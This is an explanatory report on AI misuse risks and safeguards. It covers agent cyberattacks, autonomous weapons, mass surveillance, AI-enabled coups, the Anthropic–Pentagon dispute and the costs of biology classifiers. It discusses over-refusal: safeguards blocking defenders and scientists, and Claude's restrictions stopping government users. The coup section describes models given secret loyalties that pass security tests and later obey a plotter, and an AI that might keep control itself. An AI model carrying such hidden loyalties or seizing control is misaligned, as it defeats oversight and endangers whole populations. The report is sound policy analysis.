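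Agents could make previously impractical cyberattacks feasible by trying many targets at once. Suppose an attacker needs to disable 20 power companies and has a 10% chance of success with each one. On average, a human team with time for 20 attempts would succeed twice, while a large group of agents that tries 200 companies would succeed 20 times. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that 200 suitable targets exist and that the other companies don't react to the first break-ins.

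There is some evidence that agents can attack industrial systems, but it comes only from simulations. The AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower test uses a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it by June, according to Epoch AI.

Attacking a shared supplier could be an easier way to cause widespread damage than attacking companies one by one. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. "Affect" could mean anything from a day without email to a death, so the estimate covers how far an attack could spread, not how much harm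 it would do.

Financial damage could also become catastrophic without a single large attack. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime may already cost about $500 billion a year, though it admits this is hard to estimate. If agents raised that by half, the extra $250 billion a year would be spread over a huge number of thefts and extortions. OpenAI might count this as severe harm, but a law that applies only to single incidents might not cover it.

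*5 Takes on Mythos*, by foxphilip, describes a wide range of opinion. Some people think a model like Mythos could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while others think small, freely available models can do similar things. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, urges governments to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

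Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. NotPetya is a precedent for people who include economic damage, although they have in mind something 10 or 20 times worse, but there is no precedent for a cyberattack that causes mass deaths. People also disagree about whether agents that can break into test networks and technology companies could do the same to power stations, and whether engineers could restore services quickly. The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument that agents succeed only in artificial tests. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it within days, and nothing its customers relied on stopped working. On the present evidence, an AI-assisted attack that costs tens of billions of dollars seems quite plausible, while one that kills thousands of people seems much less likely.

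### Why limits get in defenders' way

Limits on a model's cyber abilities can also hinder defenders. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and a model that refuses to write exploits can't confirm which flaws are dangerous. People who investigate attacks may also be hindered, because their evidence consists of an attacker's commands, which a model may refuse to analyze.

Hugging Face ran into this problem during the July attack, when it tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacking agents, meanwhile, were working with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

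The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face draws a more limited conclusion, advising other organisations to have their own capable model ready before an attack. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Developers can't solve the problem just by loosening safeguards for users who say they are doing defensive work. The spies of 2025 said the same, and a safeguard that allowed Hugging Face's requests on that basis might have allowed theirs. Developers can instead check who people are in advance. Under a trusted access scheme, vetted users get abilities that a developer withholds from the public. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the attack, and in October Anthropic expanded its own into three levels, with fewer restrictions for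 security professionals who qualify.

These schemes work best for organisations that have security staff and apply before they need help. A small hospital may have neither the staff to apply nor the computers to run a large open-weight model, and it can't wait for approval during a ransomware attack.

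## What if the misuser is a government or someone seeking power?

Trusted access assumes that a developer can check who a customer is and then trust them. A defence ministry would pass almost any such check, yet governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. A government has money, expert staff and legal authority, so it doesn't need a model to supply skills it can hire. It may also be one of the developer's largest customers, and it may be able to change laws that restrict it.

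But even a powerful government needs soldiers to fight, analysts to read what its spies collect and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. AI could make a government, or a faction inside one, much less dependent on them.

### Autonomous weapons in large numbers

An autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision. Some defensive weapons, such as the guns on warships that shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react, have had automatic modes for decades. Cheap autonomous drones would be a bigger change, because an army could use so many of them. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to the UN, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. It also reports that humans still control such weapons remotely.

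The need for pilots limits the size of a drone attack. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, an attack with 50,000 drones takes 50,000 pilots, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. If the drones choose their own targets, a small staff could launch them all, and the main limit would be how many drones the attacker can make or buy. Errors could also spread beyond a single pilot's drone, because a software fault may affect every drone that runs the same program.

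Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. But a force large enough to attack a whole city needs factories and supply lines, which governments are much more likely to have.

### The case for military use

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a country can't safely give them up while its rivals keep building them. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which may disable a piloted drone but not an autonomous one. An army that requires a human decision for every shot could therefore lose to one that doesn't. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update alone might make a piloted drone autonomous.

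These weapons could help prevent wars, too. A small democracy can't match the army of a large, hostile neighbour, but it might be able to afford enough drones to make an invasion hopeless. If the neighbour realises this, it may never attack.

Autonomous weapons might also kill fewer civilians. A machine doesn't panic, take revenge or shoot first because it is afraid of dying. It can wait until a target is clearly identified, since losing the machine costs only money. If such a weapon could recognise a hospital or a surrendering soldier more reliably than a frightened conscript can, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

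The argument about civilians depends on developers showing that the weapons are reliable in the confusion of a real war. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. The argument from deterrence is stronger, but it applies to weapons for use against foreign armies and doesn't justify a government turning the same technology on its own citizens.

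### What countries agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons. They have two years to draw them up, and they left open whether the rules will be binding.

The Red Cross had wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons within a year, with support from the UN secretary-general and the Pope. About 100 countries also wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. The existing laws of war still apply, but they do not specifically ban autonomous weapons.

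Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together.

### Surveillance of whole populations

Governments already collect more information than their staff can read. In the late 1980s, the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, and could still follow only part of the population closely.

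AI makes it much cheaper for a government to read everything it intercepts. Suppose it can intercept 5,000 words a day from each of 100 million people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, so the government would need over 4 million full-time readers. If an AI model can read a million words for 20 cents, the same work costs $100,000 a day. These figures are only illustrative, but the model would still be far cheaper than human readers at 100 times the price.

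Besides searching for forbidden words, an agent can work out from ordinary messages who is organising a strike, look up that person's friends and write a file on each of them. The state-linked users in Anthropic's September misuse report were already profiling dissidents, though on a much smaller scale.

The agents would make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people in a country of 100 million, they would put about a million people under suspicion. That might overwhelm a police force looking for a few terrorists, but it might not bother a government that wants to frighten its critics.

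Surveillance doesn't kill people directly, so it can easily fall outside definitions of catastrophe that count only deaths and financial damage, such as OpenAI's and California's. Its most serious danger is that a government could find and arrest its opponents before they could organise, and so stay in power for a very long time.

### Could a small group seize power?

Coups often fail because people refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers at the parliament held back, and lawmakers voted to end it within hours.

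*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, says that the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or projects. It describes three ways in which AI would help them:

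- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty. Military robots might then pass every security test and later follow the plotter's orders.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to outplan everyone else.

A coup can happen without an existing army. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson also discusses private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. An elected leader might do this without robots, for example by using AI to replace civil servants who would refuse an illegal order.

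If a ruler tried to replace soldiers and officials all at once, they would probably notice and could resist while they still had power. But a government might automate its army over many years for good reasons, such as saving money and soldiers' lives. By the time someone attempted a coup, there might be few people left who could refuse to take part.

Advanced AI is also unlikely to be limited to one group. Several companies currently have models of similar ability, and courts, rival politicians and other countries could use advanced AI to detect a plot or defend themselves. The coup argument is therefore strongest if one project gets far ahead, perhaps because its AI systems speed up its own research. However, secret loyalties could matter even without a large lead if many institutions relied on the same model.

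Someone plotting to seize power would also have to trust the AI, because a system that can take over a country for its user might be able to keep control itself. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and everyone else would hardly be safer if the plotter lost control of the system.

All of this is speculative, because the AI systems involved don't exist yet and nobody has tried such a coup. The weakest assumption is that governments will hand over so much of their work to AI without keeping people in important positions. The report's claim that coups depend on cooperation is much better supported.

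### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for two of these purposes. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

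That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). That concern would become more serious as models improve, even if they one day became reliable enough for weapons.

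The Pentagon argued that the elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception to a restriction. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. He says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

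This is a reasonable concern, because a commander can't wait for a company's permission during a battle. But Lin found in the order that Anthropic has no technical means to change, shut down or even observe a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic also said in February that it had never objected to particular military operations.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that military contractors could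 no longer do any business with it.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. She also noted that, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

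On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label on Anthropic under a separate 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

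On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supports a rehearing and says the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

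For now, the label under the 2018 law still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Even before the appeals ruling, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### What terms did other developers accept?

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. In January, he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

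OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its place, and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the published wording allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its policy, and its current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons.

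In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". OpenAI could reply that a technical safeguard, if it works, is better than a promise that the developer can't check. Anthropic's written terms were stricter, but it had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

### Do developers help to arm their own state?

Amodei has warned about AI-enabled autocracy, yet his company supplied the US military and wanted to continue. He argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and that they should set firm limits to prevent its abuse at home.

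Critics see a contradiction because a government that is democratic when it buys a system may not stay that way, and its successors inherit what it built. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protected only Americans, while its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. People in other countries might reasonably ask why their privacy matters less.

The best defence of Anthropic is that refusing all military work would leave the Pentagon with suppliers who ask for fewer limits. The events of 2026 partly support the critics, because working with the Pentagon didn't secure the two limits and the Pentagon began replacing Claude. But the dispute made the Pentagon's demands public and gave courts and voters a chance to object. A company that had never worked with the military would probably have had less influence.

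### Why thresholds and vetting do little

Developers designed most of their safeguards with criminals and terrorists in mind. These safeguards work much less well against a government or a developer's own leaders.

| Safeguard | How it stops an ordinary misuser | Why it may fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Triggers stronger protection when a model could supply dangerous skills | A government can hire the skills, and mass surveillance needs only ordinary reading and analysis |
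| User vetting | Keeps risky abilities from unknown people | A ministry passes the check, and the developer's own leaders may not need one |
| Classifiers | Block requests for things like help with a pathogen | Sorting messages looks like normal office work, and government versions may lack the blocking |
| Usage policy | Lets the developer close an account | The government may run its own copy, reject the terms or punish the developer |

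A developer may be able to do little about misuse by a government. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, has a monitoring system that scores prompts for risk, but according to Lin's order, Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't intervene.

Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to the risk of surveillance. They mostly measure what a model lets one person or team do, whereas the danger of surveillance comes from doing easy work on an enormous scale. A model could be well below every biological and cyber threshold and still be good enough to read a country's messages.

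Some safeguards against terrorists could make a seizure of power easier. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted organisations makes them harder for criminals to get, but it also concentrates the models' abilities in those organisations. Releasing the models widely would reduce that concentration but make them easier for criminals to get.

Other measures are better suited to this kind of misuse. Independent auditors could test models for secret loyalties. A military could buy AI from several suppliers and require different officials to approve its use, so that nobody could direct all of it alone. Legislatures could restrict mass surveillance regardless of which model an agency uses. A ruler might ignore or repeal such rules, but would then need the cooperation of more people, some of whom might refuse.

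## What does AI add to knowledge work, and how much of it do limits take away?

AI agents now match experienced professionals on many tasks, and they have finished a few very large projects in days or weeks. Limits on misuse preserve most of this benefit. They heavily affect a few groups, most of all biologists, because much of their ordinary research resembles work that developers want to block.

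### How well do models do professional tasks?

OpenAI created a test called GDPval in 2025 to measure how well models do real office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At first, the best model did at least as well as the expert in just under half the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2 model.

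More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that compares models with each other and rates them with the Elo system used in chess. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists ratings of 1853 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1824 for Claude Opus 5, 1723 for Fable 5 and 1711 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5.1 would beat Fable 5 about 68% of the time and Opus 5 about 54% of the time. The ratings don't show how often any of these models would beat a professional.

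The November model, Fable 5.2, improved on most tests of practical work, according to the scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | 52.6% | 74.6% |
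| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work, scored against a checklist | 61.5% | 66.1% |

The Remote Labor Index is probably the closest of these to paid work. It uses real freelance projects in fields like design, animation and architecture, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, which is a large improvement, but a reasonable client would still reject most of its work.

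Which model ranks higher also depends on the measure. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the checklist and the cheaper Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating.

### Do people get more done?

A model can do well on a test without making its users more productive, since they still have to explain the task, check the answer and fix the mistakes. Controlled studies measure productivity more directly, but they take so long that the best-known ones used models that are now far out of date.

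In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced workers improved the most, while the most experienced became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

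Programmers who know their own code well may be another exception. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. That misjudgment is a good reason to be cautious about customers' accounts of how much time a model saves them.

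METR's finding no longer describes current tools. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the results hard to interpret. In February 2026, it said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

Workers may not benefit even when AI saves them time. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours. Workers may have spent the saved time on other tasks, or employers and customers may have benefited from cheaper or better work. Agents that can finish whole projects might have larger effects, but the study was done too early to measure them.

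### Projects that used to take years

Some recent projects had far larger gains than the 15% or 40% in these studies. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the rewrite in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is partly the company's account of its own product.

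In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, while ordinary testing tries only some. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so long. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a secure operating system. The new proofs are limited in scope. One, for example, rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size.

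Both projects suited AI unusually well, because an agent could find out quickly and easily whether it had succeeded. It could compare a rewritten program's behavior with the original's, and a computer can check a proof. The same is true of a project that Anthropic reported in November, in which its new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A lawyer choosing a strategy or a manager deciding what to build can't find out right away whether the choice was right, so these projects are a poor guide to the average gain across knowledge work.

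Biology falls between the two, since some of its work happens on computers but the results need testing in a laboratory. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories tested its designs for 12 targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

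Results like this don't yet amount to new medicines, but drug companies are interested. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own new drug programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

Even without safeguards, cost can keep other scientists from benefiting from AI. In an earlier protein-design project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, more than most protein designers could afford. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model later made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks. Anthropic is giving away the improved code, so biologists can benefit from it without access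 to the model that wrote it.

### What does a limit actually remove?

A limit on misuse should be weighed against only the part of AI's benefit that it removes, not AI's total value. The size of that loss depends on how much useful work the limit blocks and how good the next-best option is.

A limit on AI can have little effect on the benefit across the economy but take away much or all of it for a particular user. Suppose a company gives an AI model 1,000 tasks a month and saves an hour on each. Safeguards send 30 of them to a weaker model, which saves 45 minutes on each. The company loses 7.5 of the 1,000 hours, or 0.75% of the benefit. A laboratory whose tasks all go to the weaker model loses 25%, and if the weaker model refuses them too, it loses all of the benefit.

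In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell introduced the term "misuse-use tradeoff" to describe how restricting what AI can do reduces both misuse and legitimate use. The tradeoff is bad if a restriction reduces legitimate use more than misuse. They think such restrictions are justified when the possible harm is high, other measures aren't enough, and there is a targeted way to intervene. So a developer should first consider whether another measure, such as screening DNA orders, would stop the same attackers with less burden on everyone else. They also look at each step between a misuser's first attempt and the final harm, since restricting one step may block far less legitimate work than restricting another.

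Anthropic sells the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing scores gives a rough measure of how much performance the safeguards take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, so the safeguards apparently reduced the score by about 8%. For the next version, the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science was only 0.7 points (74.6% against 75.3%). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger the public model's safeguards.

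These gaps are small partly because of the tasks chosen, and a test with more virology would show a larger loss. They also depend on how well the weaker model that takes over does the task. Opus 5 is almost as good as Fable 5.1 on GDPval-AA, so an office worker who gets an answer from Opus 5 loses little. But Opus 5 scored only 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 52.6% for Fable 5.1, so a scientist may lose a lot.

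Counting requests can also understate how much value a limit removes. Anthropic says the greatest opportunity for AI to help the world is in biology and medicine. If that is right, a safeguard that affects a small percentage of requests could remove a much larger percentage of the value, because delaying one drug might matter more than making thousands of spreadsheets slightly worse.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

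Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against several kinds of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, initially Opus 4.8, and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But they covered almost all of biology, so someone who wanted help understanding a blood test could be treated the same way as someone modifying a virus.

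The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Their frustration is understandable, because the company was promoting the model's scientific ability while withholding much of it from scientists.

A year earlier, Anthropic had taken a much narrower approach. When it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, as quoted in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company began broadly this time because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere, and because skilled attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

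Beneficial research can also involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier that blocked every question about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would hinder some valuable medical research.

Anthropic therefore added what it calls a safety margin: the classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to the dangerous ones. A wider margin makes a dangerous request less likely to get through, but it also blocks more people with harmless purposes. Anthropic said that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. For programmers and analysts, getting the model early with almost all biology blocked was clearly better than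 waiting. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they kept access to the models they already had.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules for which content to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% across its products. Requests that are still rerouted go to Opus 5.

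If the old classifier rerouted 100 biology requests, the new one would reroute about 15 of them. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the requests the old classifier rerouted were ones Anthropic now considers safe enough to allow. This shows how much acceptable work a rough safeguard can reroute, and how quickly a developer can reduce that amount. It doesn't prove the old classifier was a mistake, since Anthropic didn't yet have the better one.

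The August change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable still reroutes virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said at the time that the model wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. Its earlier programme of free credits had mostly supported people in the biological sciences, which meant many of them couldn't use Anthropic's best public model for their work.

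The next two releases kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. After the November release of version 5.2, three people asking Claude about biology could expect different treatment:

| User | Typical request | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | What does this blood test mean? | Usually Fable 5.2 |
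| Drug designer without special access | Help me design a molecule | Opus 5 |
| Vetted life scientist | Help me design a molecule | Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted for research |

The last of these routes is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had its first participants by late August. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the expanded programme, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

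For some work, those other models may be nearly as useful. On a protein-design test in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer might therefore gain more from looser safeguards on Opus than from access to Mythos.

Anthropic may have a conflict of interest, because it now develops drugs and also decides which other drug developers can use its strongest model. Nothing suggests that it has kept out a competitor for commercial reasons, but these decisions would raise less suspicion if an outside body made them.

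### Why do harmless requests make up most of what gets blocked?

If attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people. Suppose users send 10 million biology requests, and 10 of them are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones would block nine or ten malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in every 10,500 blocked requests would be malicious.

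These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many requests are malicious. But if malicious requests are anywhere near this rare, how much legitimate users lose depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. The table changes only that rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | About 53,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | About 10,500 |
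| 0.15% | 15,000 | About 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 105 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.15% is an 85% reduction, the same proportion as Anthropic's August improvement. Catching more attackers can mean blocking many more harmless requests. If the developer raised the catch rate from 95% to 99% by doubling false alarms, it would stop an average of 0.4 more malicious requests and block another 100,000 harmless ones.

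*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) found this tradeoff when it tested safeguards for AI models used in the life sciences at several levels of strictness. One setting wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless requests. A stricter one was harder to trick but flagged more harmless requests. Test sets often contain many borderline questions, so the rate in everyday use might be much lower.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots. In the example above, a person who asks one question has a 1% chance of being interrupted. An agent that makes 200 separate requests during a long project has about an 87% chance of at least one interruption, if the false alarms are independent. But false alarms often cluster, because a project that mentions a virus once will probably mention it again. They may therefore block a biologist all day and never affect a tax adviser.

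The same calculation applies to an attacker who needs many answers. If a classifier misses 5% of malicious requests at random, someone who needs 20 separate answers has almost no chance of getting them all, so a developer could accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. But a trick that gets one request past the classifier may also work for the other 19, so the developer has to test whether people can reliably fool the classifier, as well as how often it misses a straightforward request.

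Each false alarm also does less damage if the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. A doctor who gets a slightly worse summary of a paper loses little, but the loss may be much greater if an agent is halfway through a complicated experiment and the weaker model can't continue it.

### Which limits cost legitimate users least?

Developers can restrict dangerous help in several ways, and they often combine them. Each method mainly burdens different people.

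| Limit | How it works | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Anyone whose harmless question resembles a dangerous one |
| Classifier | A separate AI system checks requests and answers | Professionals in the restricted field |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get looser safeguards | People who don't qualify or have to wait |
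| Data filtering | The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data | Specialists who need that knowledge, including vetted ones |

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Some early chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process because the word is associated with violence. Newer models are better at using context. But because refusal training changes the model itself, a developer that wants to serve a vaccine laboratory may need to train a separate version or find another way to override the refusals.

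A classifier is easier to adjust, because the developer can improve it or switch it off for one customer without retraining the main model. But it needs computing power. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, tested in 2025, increased the cost of running the model by about 24% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Amodei more recently put the cost at close to 5% of running costs, which suggests that classifiers have become much cheaper to run.

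Classifiers can also reduce users' privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, which may worry a drug company with valuable secrets or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is introducing automated monitoring that runs on data kept in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention.

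As models improve, the same safeguard may block more useful work. A classifier that blocks protein design takes away more from a September model that can design good proteins than it did from its predecessor. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyber misuse for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. It still expected about 60% fewer interruptions per programming session than with the earlier cyber safeguards on Fable 5, partly because it now let the model look for flaws in source code. Better classifiers and more sensible rules can therefore make up for some of the useful work lost to safeguards as models become more dangerous.

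Safeguards can make progress harder to see. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower in biology than older models from the same family because they refuse some tasks. Anyone estimating the benefits or the risks therefore needs to know whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

Trusted access lets developers set stricter limits for the public than for some experts. It can cover a whole organisation, such as a life-sciences company that works with pathogens every day, or a group such as government staff with security clearances. The developer can switch off only the safeguard that interferes with these users' work. For a company studying toxins, it can leave the safeguard against computer break-ins on, because the company doesn't need that help.

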